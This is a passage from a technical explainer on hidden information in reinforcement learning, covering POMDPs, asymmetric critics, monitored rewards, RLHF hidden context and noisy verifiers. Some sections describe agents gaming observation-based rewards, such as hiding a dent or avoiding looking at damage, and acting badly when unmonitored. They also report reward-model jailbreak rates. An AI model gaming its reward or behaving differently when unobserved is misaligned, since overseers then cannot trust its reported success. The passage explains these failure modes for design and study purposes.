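| Always takes the same action, with a right first step | −98 |

The best deterministic memoryless policy, which always takes the same action, falls short of the best policy with full information by 2γR / (1 − γ). This gap is 198 here and grows without limit as R grows. Choosing each action by coin toss does much better than always taking the same one, whereas in an MDP no random policy can beat the best deterministic policy. Alternating actions does almost as well as seeing the state, and the agent only has to remember its last action.

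The robot with the gripper shows the same pattern. When it returns to the start, its gripper is closed and empty, and it should close the gripper again to pick up the object. Then the gripper is closed and full, and the robot should leave. The two situations look the same to the robot, so a deterministic memoryless policy takes the same action in both and can never complete more than one delivery. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between closing the gripper and leaving, it makes a delivery every eight steps on average. With one bit of memory, it makes one every four steps.

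Hidden information also makes the best policy harder to define. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues give an example with hidden state where raising the value of one observation lowers the value of another, so no memoryless policy is best for both. They recommend judging policies by average reward per step, though they admit this definition of "best" is somewhat arbitrary.

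These examples are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general, but *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) computed it exactly for a set of test problems. In 60% of them, it came within 20% of the best policy with a memory. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) cites several earlier studies in which random memoryless policies were close to optimal.

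It is less clear whether randomness usually helps. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that several studies found random memoryless policies better than deterministic ones, but that later experiments cast doubt on how general this is. It also cites a proof that deterministic policies with a long enough finite memory can come as close as one likes to the best deterministic policy.

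Steckelmacher and Vrancx compared neural networks with and without memory on a 10-by-5 grid with one obstacle. In one version the agent saw only its horizontal position, and in another only the direction it faced and the distance to the wall ahead. They tested each of these versions with two learning algorithms and with fixed or random starting positions, which made eight settings. The network without memory learned the task in one setting, where it drove to one side and then wandered up and down until it happened to reach the goal. A network with a gated recurrent unit, a type of memory, learned the task in all eight. When the agent could see its full position, the network without memory earned the highest scores.

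### The price in data

Even when a hidden variable leaves the problem an MDP, it makes the averages harder to learn. Suppose only 10% of parcels are fragile, and each is independent of the rest. Driving fast then pays 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, so it is better than driving slowly by 1 point. The standard deviation of a single fast trip is

30 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 9.

The typical error in an average of n trips, called the standard error, is 9 / √n. To bring it down to 0.5, half the gap between fast and slow, the robot needs

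n = (9 / 0.5)² = 324 fast trips.

Even then, fast has about a 2% chance of looking worse than slow. After ten trips the chance is about 26%, because two broken parcels in ten bring the average down to 4. A robot that could read the label would need only four trips, one at each speed with each kind of parcel, to learn every number in the table exactly.

Batches make the averages even harder to learn. If all five parcels in a batch share a label, driving fast with all of them gives the same information five times. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 then takes 324 batches, or 1,620 trips. But one fast trip is enough to decide what to do within a batch.

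The average reward is far harder to estimate when hazards are rare and penalties are large. Suppose one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision that the robot could not have foreseen, and the designer has set the penalty at 99,990 to make this the break-even rate. The standard deviation is then about 1,000 per trip, so estimating the average reward with a standard error of 0.5 takes about four million trips. Even if the collision penalty is exactly right, the agent may have no realistic way to learn its effect from the average reward alone.

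### When nobody announces which reward function is in force

The batches of parcels are a small example of a reward-mixing MDP. In this model, one of several reward functions is chosen at random at the start of each episode and applies until the episode ends. The agent is never told which one it was. Everything else, including how actions change the visible state, stays the same from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies the case of two reward functions. One application is a website whose visitors have different tastes.

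Here is an example with rewards of 0 or 1. Two reward functions are equally likely, and the table shows the probability that a delivery earns 1:

| Delivery to | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mail room | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An agent that learns only the averages sees a 50% chance of success at both reception and the mail room, so it has no reason to prefer either. But an agent that knows the whole table can start with reception, return there after a success and switch to the mail room after a failure. Its second delivery then earns 0.78 on average instead of 0.5.

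To recover the table, Kwon and colleagues use the fact that rewards in the same episode are correlated. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities of a reward for choice x under the two functions. Write p₊(x) for their average and p₋(x) for half their difference. The average product of the rewards for two choices x and y in the same episode then satisfies

E[r(x) · r(y)] − p₊(x) · p₊(y) = p₋(x) · p₋(y).

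For two visits to reception in one episode, the average product is ½ × (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.16, which is the square of p₋ for reception, so p₋ is 0.4 or −0.4. We take 0.4. For reception and the mail room, the average product is ½ × (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.13. Subtracting 0.25 leaves −0.12, so p₋ for the mail room is −0.12 / 0.4 = −0.3. Adding p₋ to the averages gives 0.9 and 0.2 for one function, and subtracting it gives 0.1 and 0.8 for the other. Taking −0.4 instead would only swap the order of the two functions.

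In a larger task, some pairs of choices can never occur in the same episode, so their correlation can't be measured. It may then be impossible to recover the true reward functions. Kwon and colleagues show that an algorithm can still find a near-optimal policy. Their algorithm explores pairs of choices, prioritizing those it can reach in the same episode. It then finds a pair of reward functions that fits the measured correlations and uses them to plan.

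Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible return. The number of episodes the algorithm needs grows as S²A² times a polynomial in H and 1/ε. Kwon and colleagues also prove that some tasks require at least on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes, so the dependence on S and A can't be improved. S and A are squared because the agent has to learn about pairs of state-action combinations, not just the average reward of each one. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 averages but 160,000 ordered pairs.

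More reward functions make the problem much harder. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, give an algorithm for any number M of reward functions, using correlations among up to 2M − 1 rewards at a time. Apart from factors that depend on H and the number of possible reward values, it needs about

(SA)^d / ε² episodes, where d is the smaller of 2M − 1 and H.

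For three reward functions and episodes of at least five steps, d is 5. With 400 state-action pairs, (SA)^d is then about 10 trillion. That is an upper bound for one algorithm, and many tasks may need far less. But the same paper proves that in some tasks the exponent must grow at least in proportion to √M. The proof uses a task in which the rewards look like fair coin tosses unless the agent completes one particular sequence of actions, so the agent has to try almost every sequence.

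The paper also shows that fewer episodes are enough in two special cases. For two equally likely reward functions, the number of episodes scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. If each reward function involves no chance, like the parcel table, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of M. These results count episodes, not computing time, and Kwon and colleagues leave open how to find a matching model efficiently for more than two reward functions.

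If episodes are very long and the reward functions differ enough, the agent can work out which function applies in each episode and then group similar episodes together. Kwon and colleagues developed their methods for cases such as medical treatment, where an episode may end before the agent can tell.

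## What a designer can do about hidden information

When rewards fluctuate in a training log, the designer can check whether the reward varies when the observation and the action stay the same. If it does, the designer can check whether earlier actions and rewards help predict it.

| Reward varies? | Past helps to predict it? | Probable cause | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Nothing hidden affects the reward, at least under this policy | Repeating the check with other behaviour |
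| Yes | No | Real chance, or a hidden variable that changes every time | Showing the agent the variable, or more data |
| Yes | Yes | A hidden variable that persists, or a forgotten event | Showing the agent the variable, or giving it a memory |

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information* (Cao and Guo, 2007) describes a robot that moves among three rooms in a row and hears a beep whenever it receives a penalty, without knowing why. It may learn that after two moves to the left and two beeps, a third move to the left will probably bring another beep. It hears these beeps because it keeps hitting the left-hand wall.

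For the courier's batches of five parcels, 30% of them fragile, the designer can make the robot drive fast with the first two parcels of each batch and check whether the second breaks when the first does. About ten batches should be enough to see the first parcel break three times. If parcels were independent, the second would break 30% of the time, so it would break in all three of those batches by luck less than 3% of the time.

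Camera images never repeat exactly, so a real robot needs a different version of the test. The designer can train one model to predict the reward from the current observation and action, train a second that also uses the history, and compare their errors on new runs. The log has to include some random actions, because a robot that always drives slowly records a 6 on every trip. The designer should test predictions of the next observation in the same way.

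A designer can't tell from a log alone whether rewards vary by chance or because of a hidden variable that changes every time. To find out, the designer has to collect candidate variables, such as the labels, and check whether they make the rewards predictable.

### Showing the agent the variable

The best remedy is usually to add the variable to the observation. If 10% of parcels are fragile, a robot that can't read the label does best by always driving fast, for an average of 7. With the label it drives slowly when it needs to, and the average rises to

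0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6,

and nothing breaks. The label is therefore worth up to 2.6 points per parcel, as much as the energy for 26 steps. If reading it costs more than that, the robot is better off without it. The reader doesn't have to be perfect. If it misreads one label in 20, the average is still about 9.3.

The robot must receive the information before it chooses its speed, and must still receive it after training, which is often impossible. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, studied a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters, some of which could weaken, die or jam open. Real robots often have no sensors to detect these faults. With four faults, an agent that received the true condition of every thruster reached its target in 82.4% of episodes, compared with 70.2% for the best agent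 without that information. The gap was widest for dead thrusters, at 80.1% against 52.2%.

### Memory and beliefs

A robot without the label may still pick up clues. Suppose its microphone hears a rattle from 60% of fragile parcels and 10% of sturdy ones. With 10% of parcels fragile, the probability that a rattling parcel is fragile is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

Under this belief, the average reward for driving fast with a rattling parcel is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the robot should drive slowly and earn 6. If it acted only on the most likely state, it would wrongly drive fast, because a rattling parcel is still more likely to be sturdy than fragile. With a silent parcel, driving fast earns about 8.6 on average. Choosing the speed by whether the parcel rattles raises the overall average reward from 7 to 8.2.

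Memory matters when the agent must combine several clues, or when a clue comes before the decision it affects. If a second bump in the floor produces a second, independent rattle, only a robot that remembers the first rattle can raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

An explicit belief requires a model of how the hidden variable behaves and how likely each clue is. Engineers more often give the policy a recurrent neural network, which updates a set of numbers after each observation and learns what information to keep in them. This needs no such model, but the network may never learn to keep the useful information. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained four recurrent networks on the thruster task with only the ordinary observations. With four faults, none succeeded more than 4.0% of the time.

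### Reward machines for past events

If the missing fact is a past event that the robot could detect when it happened, the designer can hand-code a memory of it. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, does this with reward machines. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, and a rule for moving between states when certain events occur. A second rule picks an ordinary reward function for each combination of memory state and event.

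In the example of the worn wheels, the courier's slow trips earned a reward of 6 until its first fast trip and 2 afterwards. A machine with two memory states, fresh and worn, can track this change. A fast trip moves it from fresh to worn, and a visit to the workshop moves it back. Slow trips then have a fixed reward in each memory state. To predict the next workshop visit as well, the machine must count trips up to five, which takes nine memory states.

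The agent has to receive the machine's current state as an input. Without it, the machine is just one more hidden variable.

Someone also has to choose the events and build a detector for each one, and Camacho and colleagues assume that these detectors are always available. The designer doesn't have to draw the machine, because software can build it from instructions in a formal language. One of the paper's examples is to collect wood and iron in any order and then use a factory to make a bridge. In the worst case the translation grows doubly exponentially with the length of the instruction, though Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools work well in practice. A reward machine can't help with the fragile parcels, because there is no past event for the robot to remember.

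### Letting only the critic see the hidden state

Hidden information can help with training even if the agent never receives it. In methods such as PPO, a critic estimates the agent's returns during training but isn't needed afterward, so it can use hidden information from a simulator or the dispatch office's records. This arrangement is called an asymmetric actor-critic, where the actor is the policy.

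Suppose 10% of parcels are fragile and the courier currently drives fast on half its trips. A critic without the label expects 6.5 from every trip. A critic with the label expects 8 from a sturdy parcel and −7 from a fragile one. The table shows how far each result is above or below the estimate:

| Trip | Critic without the label | Critic with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, sturdy | +3.5 | +2 |
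| Fast, fragile | −26.5 | −13 |
| Slow, sturdy | −0.5 | −2 |
| Slow, fragile | −0.5 | +13 |

With either critic, fast trips average +0.5 and slow trips −0.5, so training favours driving fast by the same amount. The label halves the variance of the training signal, so the robot needs about half as many trips to learn the same thing. The robot still can't tell the parcels apart after training, so it can earn at most 7.

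A robot that can't see the labels does poorly if it copies an agent that can. If 30% of parcels are fragile, the informed agent drives fast on 70% of trips. The robot copying it drives fast on a random 70% and averages 2.5, although always driving slowly would earn 6. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, recount that early work copied informed agents in this way, and that later researchers had to constrain the informed agent so that copying it gave the right policy.

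Early asymmetric critics were also flawed because they took only the hidden state as input, while the return depends on what the policy remembers as well. With four parcels left in a sturdy batch, a robot that has just seen a fast trip succeed will earn 40, but one that hasn't tried driving fast and plays safe will earn 24. A critic given only "sturdy, four left" must produce the same estimate for both robots, and its estimates can bias the training. Baisero and Amato fixed this in 2022 by giving the critic the whole history as well as the state, which in practice requires a second recurrent network.

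Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, proved that the state and the policy's memory are enough to predict future rewards, so the rest of the history adds nothing. The next action depends on the history only through the memory. The next state depends on the current state and that action, the next observation on the next state, and the next memory on the old memory, the action and the new observation. The same argument applies at every later step. The memory alone isn't enough, because it may leave out facts about the state that affect what happens next.

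Louette and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had ten seconds to catch another drone using a small camera image, with 20 training runs for each critic. The new critic learned faster than the one with its own recurrent network and performed at least as well by the end. In an open arena, the biased critic that saw only the state did about as well as the new one. With a wall that could hide the target, the new critic did slightly better. A fourth critic, which saw the state, the current observation and the last action, failed completely. The researchers say it failed because it lacked the history, but the critic that saw only the state had even less information and still learned, so that can't be the whole explanation.

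Lambrechts and colleagues analysed why a critic that sees the state should help. Their error bound for an ordinary critic contains a term for aliasing, which occurs when different histories leave the agent with the same memory but should lead to different beliefs. For example, a courier that forgets a breakage thinks the batch is fragile with probability 0.3, when its full history implies 1. The bound multiplies these gaps in belief by 2 / (1 − γ), or 200 at the courier's discount. The aliasing term disappears when the critic sees the state, but another error can grow because the policy has to fit advantages that depend on things it can't see. The proof covers simple linear estimates and a fixed memory. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that no detailed theory yet explains why access to hidden information helps agents that learn a model of their world.

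The critic doesn't need the full state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) showed that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the training. They also proposed two tests for choosing signals. One measures statistical dependence before training, and the other measures afterwards how much a signal improved the critic's predictions.

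In the thruster experiments, the critic received only the condition of the thrusters in addition to the ordinary observations:

| Agent | Success with four faults |
|---|---|
| No memory, trained without faults | 4.8% |
| Memory, ordinary critic | at most 4.0% |
| No memory, critic sees the faults | 66.4% |
| Memory, critic sees the faults | 70.2% |
| Memory, agent and critic see the faults | 82.4% |

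The fairest comparison for judging the critic is between the second and fourth rows, where the agents had the same kind of memory and trained on the same faults. The first agent trained without faults, so its low score is little evidence about critics. All the results come from simulation, with three training runs per method.

The same idea can help language models. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave the critic a reference answer, or the model's other attempts at the same problem and the rewards those attempts earned. The critic's input must not include anything that depends on the word being evaluated, such as the rest of the answer or the answer's score. If it included the score, the critic could predict the score perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing.

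On puzzles and programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model earned more reward with the informed critic than with an ordinary critic in all four experiments. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where a critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. The informed critic also beat the usual comparison with the group's average in every experiment that tried both. However, a critic needs extra processors, and Venkatraman and colleagues didn't match the total computation used by those two methods.

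### Rewards as evidence about the hidden state

The reward is itself a clue. Cao and Guo work out what an agent can learn from it in four cases:

| | Agent receives each reward | Agent doesn't receive them |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward function known** | Each reward updates the belief | The standard POMDP: only observations update the belief |
| **Reward function unknown** | The agent must learn patterns in past rewards | Only trial and error over whole runs, if someone reports the total |

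In an ordinary MDP with deterministic rewards, an agent that knows the reward function doesn't also need to observe the rewards, because it can compute each one from the state. It can't do this when part of the state is hidden.

Their robot in the three rooms shows how the update works. When it tries to move left, it does so with probability 0.8 and moves right with probability 0.2. If a move would take it through an outer wall, it beeps and stays put. If it starts with equal probabilities for the three rooms and tries to move left, its belief after a beep is (0.8, 0, 0.2) for left, middle and right. After silence, it is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

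Better information doesn't always change the decision. In both cases the robot should try to move right next, and from this start, alternating left and right always gives the lowest chance of a beep on the next move. In the long run, a robot that alternates hits a wall on about 22% of steps, compared with 11% for one that can see which room it is in.

For the courier's batches, rewards do change the robot's decisions. Trying one fast trip and then adapting earned 36.2 per batch on average, against 30 for always driving slowly. If the rewards stop after training, the result depends on what the robot does when it receives no reward. A robot that keeps driving fast unless it receives a −20 always drives fast and averages 5. One that drives slowly after the first fast trip unless it has received a 10 averages 25. Both averages are below the 30 from always driving slowly.

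If the reward won't be available after training, the designer can avoid this by withholding it from the policy's inputs during training. The training algorithm can still use it. Where possible, it is better to add a sensor that detects the breakage directly, so the robot can keep adapting without the reward.

### Rewarding only what the agent observes

A designer can remove the randomness by making the reward depend only on what the agent sees. For example, the courier's designer could give 10 for a fast delivery and 6 for a slow one whenever the camera shows an undamaged box. The robot could then predict every reward.

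Different states of the world can look the same. A box with a broken vase inside looks like any other box, so the reward no longer measures breakages. This removes the noise, but driving fast now always earns 10, so the robot always drives fast. If 30% of parcels are fragile, the robot averages 1 under the original table, when it could have averaged 6.

A reward based on observations also gives the agent a reason to control what it observes. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 30 whenever the camera shows broken contents. If 10% of parcels are fragile, a robot that drives fast and opens each box expects to lose 3 points per parcel, while one that never opens them loses nothing. Whether such a reward works depends on what the agent can do. A reward for undamaged-looking boxes may be fine for a robot that can't turn them round, but a robot with an arm can hide a dent by turning that side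 to the wall.

These problems are worst when the reward depends on a single observation, but it can also draw on the whole run. A reward machine can record that the parcel fell earlier, and a person can compare recordings of whole runs. The designer can also average the penalty over the agent's belief, which removes the benefit of looking away. The agent then loses 0.1 × 30 = 3 points for an unopened box, the same as the average for opened ones. This depends on accurate beliefs, and an agent with a learned model of the world may seek out situations where the model overestimates the reward.

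Even a reward based on the whole history can't recover something that no observation ever revealed.

### Rewards the agent doesn't always see

In some tasks the designer knows what to reward, but the agent sees the reward only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while nobody is home, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad.

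A monitored MDP (Mon-MDP) adds a monitor to an ordinary MDP. At each step the environment produces a reward, and the monitor determines whether the agent receives it or a symbol for "not observed". The agent can influence the monitor, for instance by switching on a sensor, but may incur a penalty for doing so. It aims to maximise the sum of all the rewards, including those it doesn't see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes these missing rewards from the problem in a POMDP, where the agent can't fully observe the state.

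Treating a missing reward as zero can teach the wrong policy. Suppose 10% of the courier's parcels are fragile and recipients report only breakages. If the designer records zero for every other trip, driving fast averages −2 and driving slowly averages 0. The robot therefore learns to drive slowly, even though the true averages are 7 for driving fast and 6 for driving slowly.

Common ways of exploring can also fail. Many algorithms assume that an unknown reward is high, so that the agent tries it. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can collect a small coin or a large one, but it sees their rewards only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the small one because it is closer. It doesn't see the reward, so it learns nothing and does the same next time. To find out which coin is worth more,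 it has to press the button, even though the best policy never does.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses some episodes to try to observe missing rewards and others to collect as much reward as it can. In the collecting episodes, it assumes that any reward it has never seen is as low as possible. In one test, a small grid contained a treasure worth 1 and some cells with a reward of −10 that the agent never saw. Even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time, the agent learned to reach the treasure and avoid those cells, while an earlier algorithm kept visiting them. The new algorithm did better than the earlier one in 43 of 48 test tasks and about equally well in the other five.

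An agent that assumes the worst will also avoid a door that hides the best reward. Rare monitoring also slows learning. In the proof by Kazemipour and colleagues, halving the smallest chance of seeing a reward doubles the number of steps on which the agent may do badly. The courier needed 324 fast trips to estimate its average reward with a standard error of 0.5. If the dispatch office scored one trip in 20 at random, the courier would need about 6,500. The algorithm also has to count visits to every state, which limits it to small problems for now.

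### When no experiment reveals the reward

Some rewards can't be learned. For example, the courier might have to leave each parcel at one of two identical-looking hatches. Behind one hatch someone collects the parcels, and behind the other they fall into a bin, but nobody ever reports back. This adapts an example from *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019), in which the agent starts in a state worth ½, and one action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. Two hypotheses about which action is the good one are equally likely, and every observation is the same under both.

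The agent could replace the reward it can't see with the reward's expected value given everything it has observed, which here is always ½. Kosoy shows that every policy has the same expected return under this substitute as under the true reward. The substitution is therefore safe if the only goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The substitution doesn't preserve regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected return and that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. At a discount of 0.99, the figures are:

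| | True reward | Substituted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that doesn't know which action is good | 50 | 50 |
| Agent that knows the environment | 99.5 | 50 |
| Regret | 49.5 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the knowledgeable agent knows which hatch is which, but this doesn't increase its return because the reward is still an average over both hypotheses. A designer who looked only at that column would conclude that a sensor behind the hatches had no value, even though it would nearly double the return under the true reward.

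Kosoy proposes to define rewards only over differences that could show up in some observation. She proves that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an estimate of the current reward that is right on average. The experiment may do damage or require extra steps. In one of her examples, an agent shapes metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look ruins the shape. In another, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. In the hatch example, a receipt from whoever collects the parcel would be enough.

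## Hidden information in human and automatic grading

Many rewards come from a grader, either a person who picks the better of two answers or a program that checks an answer against a key or a set of tests. Graders usually have information that the model in training never receives, so the same answer to the same prompt can earn different rewards. When the rewards are numbers, the model learns from their average over the hidden information, but rewards learned from people's comparisons don't average in this way.

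### From comparisons to a reward

Engineers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score u that predicts their choices. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(a beats b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two answers have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher about 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the chatbot then trains with those scores as its reward.

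The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are who made the comparison, which instructions they followed, and even the day of the week, if it changes what they prefer. Ordinary inconsistency in people's judgments also fits the definition.

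Suppose 80% of users prefer answer B by 1 unit, and the other 20% prefer answer A by 10 units:

| | Value to 80% of users | Value to 20% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Answer A is better on average, but each comparison counts equally, however much the user cares. B wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and the chatbot learns to give B.

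Numerical ratings would give the opposite result. If users rate each answer and the reward model minimises its squared error, its score for A settles at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and its score for B at 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression of this kind always converges to the average utility. They add that this isn't always better, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

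In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of its answers therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

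The courier could learn the wrong speed for the same reason. Suppose 30% of parcels are fragile, and a dispatcher who can read the labels compares a fast and a slow trip with the same parcel. The dispatcher prefers the fast trip whenever the parcel is sturdy, which is in 70% of comparisons, so the courier learns always to drive fast, even though fast trips average 1 point and slow trips average 6 under the original points.

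A better algorithm can't fix this using comparisons alone. If the 20% preferred A by only 2 units, every comparison would come out the same, but B would have the higher average utility, 0.8 to A's 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that turns comparisons into a single set of scores fails to rank the options by average utility in at least one case.

### The Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, the probability that an answer beats an alternative drawn at random.

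The proof starts from the point where training stops, because no change to any score improves the fit. For answer a, this happens when

Σ σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all other answers c,

where p(a, c) is the share of comparisons in which a beats c. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number in the data. Now add half a win to both sides, as if a had tied with itself. The left side becomes a sum over every answer, and it is the same increasing function of the score whichever answer a is. A higher score therefore always goes with more wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind, for unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real reward models meet neither condition exactly, so they only approximate the Borda ranking.

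*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how odd that ranking can be. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all the pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest score, even though blue would win if green weren't an option.

The blue supporters can change the result by lying. If two of them claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins while blue stays at 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

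Borda count works well where people agree. If everyone prefers a to b, a beats everything that b beats in each person's ranking, so a scores higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this to learn safe behaviour from a crowd with mixed preferences. The Borda ranking also matches the ranking by average utility when the hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution for every answer.

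### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset from Anthropic. People chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers in half of the comparisons, and the more harmless one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which criterion people used, so the criterion is hidden context.

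The researchers then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Their jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and predicts

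P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical one, gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. Answers that people judge inconsistently get a wide range. A cautious designer can then rank answers by the bottom of their range, and the researchers used the 1st percentile. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe one has 1 and 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −2.7, against −0.2 for the safe answer.

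| Reward model | Comparisons used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

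Learning a distribution raised the jailbreak rate unless the researchers ranked answers by the distribution's 1st percentile. Ranking this way lowered accuracy by about two points compared with the standard model. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

The distributions also help to detect unrecorded hidden context. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. For the version that uses a mean and a standard deviation, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

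Much of the later work looks for better ways to count votes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In the colour example, that policy always picks blue. It still picks B when 80% of users prefer B slightly, because it uses the same votes, which don't record how strong a preference is. The paper's own aim is a policy that reflects each group in proportion to its size. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case where the strategy with the highest total utility is never the best for any single query, so Borda count ranks it second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. A designer who cares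 how much each person gains therefore also has to collect ratings or some other measure of preference strength.

### Graders with constant error rates

When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can grade it. An answer checker compares the model's answer to a maths problem with a key, and unit tests run code on sample inputs. The model has no access to the key or the tests. Training on such grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the grader is called a verifier.

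Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, for instance because it is in an unexpected format. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that pass (false positives) and FN the share of right answers that fail (false negatives). If a fraction q of the model's answers are right, the observed success rate is

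q × (1 − FN) + (1 − q) × FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × q.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), whose survey *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of verifier errors, report measurements on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to the observed rate when a model improves from 50% to 60% right:

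| Verifier | 1 − FP − FN | Observed at q = 50% | Observed at q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.896 | 44.8% | 53.8% |
| Language model | 0.502 | 58.7% | 63.7% |

The better model scores higher with either verifier, as it does whenever both error rates are constant and add up to less than 1. The errors therefore don't change which policy is best, but they shrink the difference between policies' scores, which makes learning harder. If the error rates add up to exactly 1, the grades contain no information about correctness, and if they add up to more than 1, worse models score higher.

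Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. They flipped test results at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False positives | False negatives | 1 − FP − FN | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
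| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved, barely changed or collapsed, as the formula predicts. False positives did somewhat more damage than false negatives, although the formula treats them the same.

### Does random noise lower the final result?

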